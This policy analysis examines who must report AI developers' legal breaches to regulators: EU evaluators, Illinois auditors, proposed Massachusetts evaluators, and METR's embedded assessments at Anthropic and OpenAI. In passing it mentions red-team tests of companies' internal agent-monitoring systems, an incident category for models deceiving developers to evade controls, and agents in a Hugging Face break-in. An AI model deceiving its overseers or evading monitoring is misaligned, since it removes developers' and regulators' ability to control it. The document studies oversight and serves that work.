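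An evaluator who finds that a model can help design a pathogen can therefore expect the AI Office to learn of it if the developer is honest. But she might also notice, while talking to staff, that the developer never ran the cybersecurity evaluation it lists in its Model Report. Her report covers the biological tests she ran. The code doesn't require her to comment on whether the rest of the Model Report is true, and she may not see it before the developer sends it.

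The code gives evaluators one possible way to report directly to the regulator. The developer must either describe the access and resources it gave the evaluators or arrange for them to send that information to the AI Office themselves. Under the second option, an evaluator who got four days and no chains of thought could tell the AI Office so. But the developer chooses between the options, and a developer that gave little access has good reason to write the description itself.

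The developer also promises not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators for testing a model after its release or publishing what they found. In exchange, the evaluators must not disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger the public or use their findings as threats. They must also follow the developer's disclosure procedure, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. The promise covers testing and publication but doesn't mention telling a regulator about a false statement in a Model Report.

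### The resulting gap

| | Notified body | Authorised representative | External evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examines | A high-risk system and how its developer manages quality | Documentation about a model | The model itself |
| Must report | Its own decisions against a certificate | Resigning over a suspected breach, with reasons | Nothing |
| Recipient | Notifying authority | AI Office | None |
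| Deadline | None stated | Immediately | None |

The authorised representative has the broadest duty to report on models but isn't required to understand them. An external evaluator could write to the AI Office on her own initiative, but her contract may prevent it, and she lacks the formal right to complain that companies building on a developer's model have. A developer that hasn't signed the code of practice may not have an external evaluator.

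One reasonable argument for leaving things this way is that there are few evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, says few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments of frontier models, and that the lack of technical standards makes their results hard to compare. Its members have an interest in the matter, but the code also recognises the shortage and makes an exception for developers who look for an evaluator and can't find one. If a duty to report put evaluators off, more developers could truthfully claim this exception and release their models without any external evaluation.

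A developer that thought the duty too risky could also leave the code and stop using external evaluators. The Act doesn't require such evaluators, developers can comply with it by means other than the code, and the 2026 amendments describe such codes as having "limited legal effect". Charnock and colleagues, who want evaluators to have much deeper access, acknowledge that developers may fear the discovery of "improprieties" that create legal risks. They recommend taking serious concerns to the developer's board, and to a government body if other mechanisms fail, but they don't propose a legal duty to report.

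Neither of the Act's existing duties would suit an evaluator. A notified body reports when it acts against a certificate, and evaluators don't issue certificates. A representative has to resign, and an evaluator who resigned would lose access to the model just when she had found something wrong with it. The code is also voluntary, so a developer that departs from it hasn't necessarily breached the Act. To know whether there was anything to report, the evaluator would have to work out whether the developer had met Article 55 in some other way.

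Finally, the AI Office doesn't depend entirely on what evaluators volunteer. It receives the Model Report, can ask for more samples of the model's answers in each test, and can demand documents or commission its own evaluation. This argument is fairly good for dangerous capabilities, since an honest developer will already have passed on the evaluators' results and the Commission can test the model again. It is much weaker for a cybersecurity evaluation that never took place, because the AI Office would need some reason to doubt the Model Report before investigating, and the evaluator may be the only outsider who could give it one.

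## Illinois and Massachusetts: who delivers the outside expert's findings

Illinois will make the largest developers pay an outsider to look for breaches, whereas an evaluator under the EU code of practice might come across one by chance while testing for something else. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, Public Act 104-0538, became law on 6 July 2026, and its annual audits begin in 2028. The auditor must describe any material breach in a signed report but gives the report to the developer, which then sends a redacted copy to the state. Later in July 2026, the Massachusetts Senate passed a bill that would copy this arrangement for auditors and add evaluators, who would publish their own reports on how dangerous the models are.

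### What an Illinois auditor checks

The audit requirement applies to "large frontier developers", which are companies that train a frontier model and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A company that first qualifies after the start of 2028 gets 90 days before the requirement applies. A start-up with a very large model but little revenue doesn't need an audit, though it still has to report serious incidents.

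The auditor checks compliance with Section 10 of the Act. This section requires a large developer to:

- publish a safety framework and follow it;
- publish a transparency report with each new model;
- send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally;
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about these risks or about its compliance with its framework.

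Much of the work will probably be comparing what a developer did with what it promised in its framework. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, a non-profit that supported the bill, told WIRED that without such a check "AI companies grade their own homework" (*Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*).

The audit doesn't cover the rest of the Act. Section 15, for example, gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident once they have facts that support a reasonable belief that one has occurred. An auditor who discovered that a developer had left an incident unreported for a month wouldn't have to mention it unless the delay also broke a promise in the developer's framework. The delay might well do that, because every framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to incidents.

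Auditors must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by hiring specialists. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. A firm that owned shares in the developer would fail this test, but it is less clear whether a firm that also sold the developer tax advice worth ten times the audit fee would fail. The developer chooses the auditor and can choose a different one the next year.

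The auditor is entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published under the Act. But the developer may make her read them on its premises, restrict note-taking and copying, and bind her to confidentiality. Without notes or copies, she would find it hard to defend a finding that the developer disputed. The right of access covers materials but doesn't mention interviewing staff or testing the model, so she might see a suspicious log without being able to question the person who wrote it.

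Her report must include:

- whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10;
- any "material deviations", with an explanation, the rationale for them and recommendations;
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the developer has given the senior staff responsible for compliance enough authority;
- the people involved, any conflicts of interest, the methods and the kinds of information reviewed;
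- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

The Illinois General Assembly didn't define "material". Publishing a transparency report a day late is presumably immaterial, and skipping a promised biosecurity test is surely material. If the framework promised tests by two outside groups and the developer used only one, the auditor would have to decide whether the difference was material. The report also has no obvious place for a suspicion she couldn't confirm, although she could list the documents she reviewed and let readers notice what was missing.

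### From the auditor to the state

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to have an outside biosecurity test done before every release, but releases a model without one in February 2028. An auditor it hires in September discovers the omission in October and delivers her report on 1 December. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and to send the redacted copy to the attorney general and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. State officials might first hear about the missing test on 31 December, ten months after the release and at least two months after the auditor found out.

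The Act never requires the auditor to contact the state, even if her findings are urgent. It also sets no deadline for finishing the report. A developer that disliked a draft could argue about it for weeks, and its 30 days would start only when it received the finished report.

The penalties apply to the developer. It can be liable for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one if it skips the audit, fails to publish or send the report, makes a prohibited false statement or breaks its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue. The auditor has a duty to tell her client about a material deviation, but the Act has no penalty if she leaves one out. Signing a false certification might still get her into trouble under other laws or with a professional body.

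The Act wouldn't help an auditor who wanted to call the attorney general about her findings. It lets the developer impose confidentiality requirements and makes no exception for talking to regulators. Its whistleblower protections are for "covered employees", meaning the developer's own staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. The auditor may therefore be unable to tell the state what she found, even though the state will eventually read her findings.

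The developer may redact what is "necessary" to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what it has removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. It would struggle to argue that the absence of a test was a trade secret. It could more plausibly redact details that would show how serious the omission was, such as what the model can do with pathogens.

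The Act lets state officials request access to the report, but they get the same redacted version as everyone else. It also exempts unredacted audit reports and auditors' working papers from public-records requests if the state obtains them, so the drafters evidently thought that it sometimes would. The state might obtain them through a lawsuit, for example. The developer must keep the unredacted report until five years after the model's deployment ends, which preserves the evidence.

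A developer must publish a copy of the auditor's own report, so it can't simply rewrite the findings. If its summary claimed full compliance when the report listed a missing test, the summary would probably violate the ban on misleading statements. The state should therefore learn of a clear breach eventually, but the arrangement is much weaker if the breach is urgent or if the developer may redact the important part.

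A future federal law could also replace the Illinois audit. If federal rules are equivalent to or stricter than the Act, including on independent audits, the agency must designate them, and a developer can then comply with them instead. The federal rules wouldn't have to require incident reports to Illinois.

### The public channel for incidents

Section 15 gives outsiders a way to contact the state directly, but only about critical safety incidents. The agency must set up a mechanism through which developers and members of the public can report the date of an incident, what happened, why it qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. There are four kinds of incident:

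- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or modification, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the Act defines by reference to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

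The missing biosecurity test is none of these. The Hugging Face break-in caused no reported injuries, so it could have qualified only as the last kind, and only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The agency and the attorney general "shall review" incident reports from developers but "may review" those from the public. They don't have to reply to either kind of report. The Act exempts the reports from public-records requests, which gives a reporter's identity some protection, but it doesn't override confidentiality clauses. An independent researcher with no contract can report freely, but she would rarely know that a model had deceived its developer during internal use. An auditor or evaluator working inside the company might know, but she is more likely to have signed a confidentiality agreement.

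### The Massachusetts evaluation

The Massachusetts provision is part of a $575 million economic development package that the state Senate approved on 24 July, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026). The package already contained rules for frontier developers. The Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), an amendment that Senator Rush offered on 23 July, added risk reports, audits and evaluations.

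The Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3228* (2026) is the package as passed. Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, places the AI provisions in Section 164. The passed version, as Ryan (2026) describes it in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, matches the amendment on the main points, including an annual compliance review and published evaluations at least every 120 days. The details below follow the amendment's wording.

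The annual audit would work almost exactly as in Illinois, with the developer publishing the report and sending a redacted copy to the attorney general. The evaluation is new. A large developer would have to publish a report on the catastrophic risks of its models and update it at least every 180 days. It would also have to hire at least one outside evaluator within 30 days of publishing each risk report and have an evaluation done at least every 120 days.

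The evaluator would assess each type of catastrophic risk for herself, taking the developer's safeguards into account. She would also assess how far the models can automate AI research, and whether that makes the risks greater or harder to monitor. Then she would review the developer's latest risk report and judge whether:

- the information in it is adequate and complete;
- its methods are rigorous;
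- the redactions in the public version are appropriate;
- she disagrees with any of its claims, including the overall level of each risk.

The last item makes it harder for an evaluator to stay silent about a disagreement. Suppose a developer rates the risk of its model helping to make a biological weapon as low, but the evaluator's tests suggest the risk is moderate. Without this requirement, she could publish her results and leave readers to notice the conflict. Under the amendment, she would have to state her disagreement, and if she wrote that she had none, she would be signing that statement.

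She would also get better access than an Illinois auditor. The developer would have to give her its most capable frontier models as well as the relevant documents, and reasonable answers to relevant questions. It could impose the same kinds of security restrictions, but they would have to be "reasonable," a word the Illinois provision doesn't use.

The evaluator would have to publish a public version of her report herself within 30 days of giving the report to the developer, and the developer would have to link to it. The amendment doesn't require anyone to send the evaluation to the attorney general, who would presumably read it online. It sets no specific penalty for an evaluator who fails to publish.

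Auditors and evaluators would have to write to the attorney general once, before accepting an engagement. They would certify that they had no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer, and disclose how they were funded, their other current or recent work for it and anything else that might reasonably affect their independence. The letter would come too early to report a breach found during the work, but the attorney general would know who was examining which developer, and so whom to ask if a published report seemed to lack detail.

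The attorney general would also have a year to produce a plan for the evaluation industry. The plan would include publishing standards for evaluators' qualifications, exploring a licensing system, supporting new organisations and, if the legislature provided money, supplementing evaluators' funding. The attorney general could also rate evaluators on criteria such as their reasoning and their record of finding material risks. These ratings would give evaluators a commercial reason to find problems, which they otherwise lack. But the criteria also include feedback from developers, who could use it to mark down a strict evaluator.

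### What a developer could delay or redact

| | Illinois audit | Massachusetts audit | Massachusetts evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Compliance with Section 10, including the developer's framework | Compliance with similar rules, but not those on risk reports | How dangerous the models are, and whether the risk report is sound |
| Frequency | Every year | Every year | At least every 120 days |
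| Who publishes | The developer | The developer | The evaluator |
| Deadline | 30 days after the developer receives the report | 30 days after the developer receives the report | 30 days after the evaluator delivers the report |
| What the state gets | A redacted copy from the developer | A redacted copy from the developer | The public version |

Developers could delay all three by handing over documents late. A two-month delay matters less in an annual audit than in an evaluation due every 120 days, where the developer itself would soon be in breach.

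An Illinois developer can hold a finished report for the full 30 days, and might decide to hold it longer, since the maximum fine for a first violation is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company that the audit covers. A Massachusetts developer couldn't hold back an evaluation, because the evaluator would publish it. The developer could still ask the evaluator to wait until day 30, and she might agree if she wanted to be hired again.

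The amendment limits the grounds for redacting an evaluation but doesn't specify who decides what to remove. If the evaluator decides, the developer can only try to persuade her. If the developer decides, the evaluator has less control over what is published, although she could still check that the developer had removed nothing else. An Illinois auditor has no role in preparing the public copy of her report.

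The evaluator's freedom to publish is also limited because her job is to assess danger. The auditor looks for breaches, and the auditor's report would still go through the developer. If a Massachusetts developer skipped a promised biosecurity test, the auditor would have to record it, but the evaluator wouldn't have to. She might expose it anyway, because she could hardly call the risk report complete if she asked for the test results during her review and the developer had none. Readers might then learn about the missing test months before the annual audit came out, though not necessarily that skipping it was illegal.

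The amendment excludes the risk report from the audit, so the evaluator would also be the only outsider whose job included checking it. The report must contain enough evidence for a reasonable person to reach a similar conclusion about the risk. A finding that it doesn't would be evidence of non-compliance, even if the evaluator didn't call it that.

None of the three has a faster process for urgent findings. An evaluator who found on her first day that a public model gave expert help with a nerve agent could wait until she finished her report, and then another 30 days, without breaking any rule in the amendment.

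### Who supports the Massachusetts bill, and where it stands

Ryan reported that Anthropic called the proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". The company already has risk reports and embedded assessments, so it would probably have to change less than its rivals. Google and OpenAI oppose the provision, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Information. OpenAI wrote to legislators in August urging them to copy Illinois instead.

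OpenAI's Donnie Fowler compared the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection that checks the brake lights and windscreen wipers, and the Massachusetts evaluation to taking the engine apart and rebuilding it. The comparison fairly describes the extra work, but the law would be aimed at catastrophic risks, which a superficial inspection wouldn't reveal.

OpenAI also warned that the reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect people against the risks legislators fear. This could happen if evaluations took up the time of the staff who prepare releases. But the amendment ties the timing of evaluations to the calendar and to risk reports, and doesn't make a developer wait for an evaluation before releasing a model. Ryan reported that the state couldn't use the findings to halt development. OpenAI's argument about inconsistency is stronger, since a developer might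 have to give several states different reports on different schedules.

The House passed its own version of the package, which has no rules for frontier AI, by 148 votes to 2 on 8 July. Mendelsohn writes that six legislators have been trying to reconcile the two versions since 30 July. One of them is Senator Barry Finegold, who sponsored the AI provisions. He has argued that states should act while federal rules are missing, and he repeated this view at an event covered by Moberg (2026) in *Massachusetts lawmaker says AI growth and guardrails can coexist*.

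The two chambers were still negotiating in early December. The House's chief negotiator said legislators might not finish all 12 of the bills then in conference, while his Senate counterpart was optimistic. If the chambers don't agree by 5 January 2027, the bill will lapse with the session. Governor Maura Healey would also have to accept the AI rules, which she left out of her own proposal. The amendment's start date for audits and evaluations is 1 January 2027, so a last-minute deal might need a new start date.

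### Are there enough competent evaluators?

Trade associations made the shortage of auditors their main argument against the Illinois bill. NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* reports that NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress called the audits premature because there were no certified auditors, established methods or agreed safety standards. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill anyway. New York's legislature had passed a similar audit requirement, but it was dropped from the state's law during months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry.

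NYU Stern considers the argument weak. Developers have about 18 months between the law's signing and the first audits, and firms are more likely to train auditors once they know that developers must hire them. According to Developments Today's *Illinois moves toward mandatory outside audits for frontier AI labs*, supporters expect developers to turn to Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, or perhaps to members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of research groups.

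The Illinois audit mostly requires comparing records with promises, which accounting firms know how to do. The Massachusetts evaluation needs people who can test for dangerous capabilities, and they are much scarcer. If eight developers qualified, the state would require at least 24 evaluations a year, covering every category of catastrophic risk. The Forum has only twelve member organisations, and not all of them test models. Developers could divide an evaluation among several specialists, and evaluators could reuse much of their work from one round to the next, but the first year would be difficult. The attorney general's standards might not be ready by then.

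More evaluators wouldn't solve the problem if their methods were unreliable. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported doubts about the state of the science and the field's independence. Johnson (CalMatters, October 2026) described how hard it is to audit a technology with so many uses. California's governor had asked a group of experts to recommend by November whether the state should define an adequate AI audit. New York is instead backing a centre at Binghamton University that will test AI systems itself and train researchers (Slashdot's *New York Launches Nation's First State AI Testing Program* (2026)).

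Another objection is that, without agreed standards, private auditors would be making subjective judgements about companies. Two auditors might disagree about whether the same internal controls were adequate. In Illinois the room for such disagreement is fairly small, because the auditor mainly compares a developer's conduct with the developer's own written commitments. A company that wants less subjectivity can write more precise commitments.

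The objection has more force in Massachusetts, where the evaluator would judge the level of risk. But someone has to make that judgement, and at present it is the developer, which has more to gain from a low estimate. The developer and the evaluator would both have to publish their reasoning, so readers could compare the two. The amendment also lets a developer hire more than one evaluator, and a disagreement between them would help show how uncertain the risk is.

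Evaluators' independence may be harder to secure than their competence. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator behind California's new evaluator laws, told Johnson that evaluators say they have to be careful "because we want them to let us back in". Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that many of the Forum's members share funders and staff with the AI industry. One member's chief executive used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. A regulator would want to know about these ties, though they don't show that anyone has softened a finding.

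In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises the Forum's written independence standard for omitting recent employment, past consulting and pending job offers. The Massachusetts certification would cover recent work for the developer and probably a pending job offer, since an offer could reasonably be expected to affect independence. Illinois requires auditors to list their conflicts of interest only in the final report.

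Strict rules on independence would also make the shortage worse, since so many qualified people have worked for developers. Public or pooled funding, which the Massachusetts plan allows for, would reduce evaluators' dependence on developers' fees. But the developer would still choose which evaluator gets access, so the evaluators who spoke to Bauer-Kahan would still have reason to be careful.

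## Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI: reporting by agreement

Outsiders have so far examined AI developers most closely under private agreements. During 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI let evaluators into their offices for embedded assessments, and the terms of each visit determined what the evaluators could see and publish. No law required the companies to let them in or required the evaluators to report their findings to a regulator.

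Most of the evaluators came from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. Others came from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control.

### The visits

In March one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of the company's system for monitoring its own AI agents. Charnock and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. The employee found several previously unknown weaknesses, and Anthropic fixed one bug less than 24 hours after METR identified it. METR published a general account of the exercise. It also used the findings in a wider report on four developers, but readers of that report can't always tell where supporting context is missing.

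The visit to OpenAI in July and August followed the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI first agreed to two days. When the evaluators from METR and Redwood found limitations in early versions of their report, OpenAI agreed to two more visits, which brought the total to six days. The evaluators asked how OpenAI had put together the data they were analysing, and requested a fuller set of transcripts. They couldn't inspect the infrastructure data directly, and there was so much agent activity that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Their detailed public report describes these limits. In October METR published an account of another exercise at OpenAI, in which one METR employee and one Redwood employee spent three weeks testing the company's internal monitoring and again found new weaknesses.

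METR's longest stay was at Anthropic, where it worked from 12 August to 29 October to find out how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews with staff and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis. By mid-October six METR employees had equipment and desks at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

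METR published its conclusions on 5 November. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

### Who controls the text

The terms of publication vary a lot, even between METR's assessments of the same company. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's feedback. When METR (2026) evaluated Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, METR drafted a summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final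 text.

| METR's work | Access | Developer's rights over the text | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents after the break-in (with Redwood) | Six days on site, without queries to the main model | Could redact any non-public information, except an agreed description of the scope and terms | A detailed report that explains how much the redactions matter |
| Misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report | The internal version of the report | Could veto publication or redact any part | No redactions |
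| Claude Mythos 5.2 before release | The model, a questionnaire and a researcher interview | Could review and edit the summary | METR approved the final text |
| Acceleration of research at Anthropic | Interviews and internal data over eleven weeks | Could redact any non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence |

The last of these caused a dispute. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended on them, and it published a table showing which important evidence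 it could and couldn't discuss.

That right could help a regulator. Suppose an embedded evaluator finds that a developer skipped a safety test it had promised in its published framework. The omission is non-public information, so under these terms the developer could redact it. The evaluator could still disclose that one of her findings depended on something the developer had removed, and an attorney general who noticed could demand to know what it was. This is a very weak alert, since it doesn't reveal whether the missing material is a breach or a trade secret.

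Liam Byrne, the chair of a UK House of Commons committee, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask about the basis for the redactions. In a reply dated 4 December, White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and described it as a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

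Anthropic's reason for keeping the evidence out of a public report is fairly good. If the evidence shows how to do AI research faster, publishing it could speed up the whole industry, which is the problem METR was investigating. It is a weaker reason for withholding the evidence from a regulator that has to keep secrets, such as the EU's AI Office. A parliamentary committee falls in between, because part of its job is to inform the public. But if a developer can refuse both, the only outsiders who have seen the evidence are the evaluators, who have agreed not to share it.

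### When METR disagreed with Anthropic

METR has used its freedom to publish its conclusions to disagree with Anthropic in public, most clearly over the risk report that Anthropic released in August. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the report's public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

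METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. It thought that describing this as about two would have been more informative than describing it as less than two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's own "early warning threshold".

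METR and Anthropic had disagreed publicly before. In May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a survey about the use of its models that METR considered too small and too coarse to show much about the overall level of risk.

Anthropic's wording in August probably didn't break any law then in force. The most relevant one is California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it, but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. "Not yet by a factor of 2" matched Anthropic's central estimate. Leaving out the doubt recorded in the private version was arguably misleading, but a court would have to find that the omission was material,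 which would be difficult because METR agreed that the risk was low.

SB 53 also requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. If Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by July, and its framework required it to act as a result, failing to act would have been a breach. METR found only that a crossing was plausible. If the law had required evaluators to report any suspected breach, METR might have had to check what the framework required and perhaps contact the attorney general, but it would have had nothing to report under a duty limited to known breaches.

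EU law wouldn't have helped much either. The Commission can fine a developer for giving it misleading information in response to a formal request, but Anthropic wrote the risk report for the public. An Illinois auditor might examine a statement like this, but not before 2028.

A duty to report non-compliance would therefore probably have missed this case, in which an outside expert publicly disagreed with a developer. METR could speak because its agreement let it publish its conclusions whether or not anyone had broken a law. It also needed to see both versions of the report. A regulator who read only the public one would have had no reason to think Anthropic was less certain in private.

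### Whom an embedded evaluator could tell

A public report is a poor way to raise an urgent problem, or one that would help attackers if they read about it. Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the research institute GovAI, set out four options for escalation:

- **No formal procedure.** The evaluators tell the developer, which decides what to do. METR's March exercise at Anthropic seems to have worked this way. It is the easiest arrangement for a developer to accept, but evaluators have nowhere to turn if the developer does nothing.
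- **A senior employee responsible for safety.** Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is an example. This person has to review the findings and oversee the response, but may have reasons to play down bad news or may lack the authority to order an expensive fix.
- **An independent oversight body.** This could be the board, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. It helps only if the body is independent of management and can compel action.
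- **A government body.** The evaluators write a tailored and largely unredacted report. The developer and the evaluators agree in advance which agency would get it, how serious a finding must be and what they would still have to remove.

The paper recommends that evaluators start with the senior employee and take serious or unresolved concerns to the oversight body. They would go to a government only in exceptional cases, when the other steps had failed. Financial auditors also escalate concerns in stages, but they have a legal duty to do so, whereas GovAI's proposal would depend on what each developer agreed to. The paper lists the government stage as a later priority rather than recommending it for immediate adoption, and says it will probably be hard to establish while the assessments are voluntary.

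This order makes sense for a technical weakness, since the developer is the one who can fix it. It works less well for a breach of the law. If the evaluator discovers that staff invented a test result, the first person she tells may be the one who approved it, and the company gets time to prepare its defence. The paper lists potential legal violations as a reason to contact a government, so an agreement could let her skip the earlier stages in such a case.

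An evaluator on a short visit also has trouble knowing when to escalate. She may leave before the developer decides whether to act, and might learn that it did nothing only if it invites her back. The paper recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. One advantage of these is that evaluators would still be there to see whether the developer acts.

The paper also calls for protections for individual evaluators who bypass the agreed procedure. An evaluator should be able to take a reasonably held concern about serious risks or wrongdoing to the relevant authorities without retaliation from the developer or her own organisation. Her employer might well have a motive to retaliate, because if she reports a developer to the attorney general, her colleagues could lose access to that developer and perhaps to others.

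To make this possible, the assessment agreement would preserve any whistleblowing rights she already has and add an exception to its confidentiality clause. It could also include a contractual safe harbour for good-faith testing within the agreed scope. The paper acknowledges that it may be difficult to define which information an evaluator could disclose. The developer would also have to agree to a promise of this kind, and a small non-profit that badly wants access is in a weak position to insist on one.

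The AI Evaluator Forum, the coalition of research groups, has published minimum conditions for embedded assessments. Charnock and colleagues cite them for the following requirements on evaluators:

- keeping full editorial control over their reports;
- disclosing and managing conflicts of interest;
- avoiding significant commercial ties to the developer;
- refusing payments or other rewards that depend on the outcome.

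METR's autumn assessment seems to meet the financial conditions, since free model use for the assessment itself is hardly a significant commercial tie. It is more doubtful that METR had full editorial control. Anthropic didn't rewrite METR's conclusions, but a right to redact any non-public information gives a developer a lot of influence over how convincing a report is. The veto in the older agreement was incompatible with full editorial control, even though Anthropic never used it. An evaluator could meet all these conditions and still not be allowed to contact a regulator.

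### From promises to legislation

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators on an ongoing basis. They would verify that the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains models as well as the finished products. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported that they would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and could publish without the company's editorial control.

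Amodei also proposed limits on redaction. A developer could remove information that was security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but couldn't remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. This would allow less redaction than METR's November report, for which Anthropic still had the right to redact anything non-public. The limits might not have changed that report much, because Anthropic describes what it removed as highly commercially sensitive.

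OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then also promised independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support for the idea. The companies that signed the White House accord in September pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early discussions with Hugging Face.

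Any of these companies could change its mind. In November Amodei proposed legislation that would require developers to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and auditing, and host embedded evaluators. It would also pace frontier AI development, and the government could block risky training. To limit how fast AI improves itself, a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Embedded evaluators would help enforce this wait, because it would be hard to tell from outside whether a company was already using the new model in its research.

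The framework that Anthropic proposed in June, summarised in its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, is more detailed. According to The Decoder, developers would have to release a risk report at least every six months and would face civil penalties for false statements. The framework would also set up a system for rating and assigning evaluators, to keep developers from shopping for a lenient one.

An evaluator who recognised a false statement in a risk report still wouldn't have to alert the agency. If Congress made embedded evaluators compulsory without addressing this, their contracts with developers could still determine whether they were allowed to alert the agency. The Massachusetts Senate's bill would at least make evaluators publish their own reports.

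### Would a duty to report cost evaluators their access?

While assessments are voluntary, a developer can refuse to host an evaluator if it fears what she might report. METR explained in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the wider report on four developers, that it needs strong working relationships with companies. This was one reason it offered them a "silent exit option" and set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. In some cases it also left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, and dropping a weak claim is often good practice. But METR made these choices without any duty to report, and such a duty would give developers more to fear from hosting an evaluator.

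Charnock and colleagues also warn that an embedded evaluator may learn legally relevant information, which could trigger reporting obligations, and that developers might respond by hosting fewer assessments or allowing less access. The burden would also fall on the wrong companies, because only developers that invited evaluators in would risk being reported to the authorities.

But developers already run some of this risk. The paper cites the case of Capital One, an American bank. A federal court ordered the bank to give its opponents in a lawsuit a security consultant's report on a data breach. An evaluator's notes could end up in court in the same way. A developer that hosts evaluators has therefore already accepted that damaging findings might get out, and a duty to report would make disclosure more likely and much faster.

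Some evidence also suggests that developers tolerate criticism. METR publicly faulted Anthropic's reasoning in May, and by August it had far more access to the company than before. OpenAI agreed to extend the Hugging Face investigation after the evaluators identified limitations in what they had received. But both companies wanted to look open to scrutiny, and OpenAI had just had a very public failure. A critical review also does a company much less harm than a report that leads to a fine, so these cases don't show how either company would react to a legal duty.

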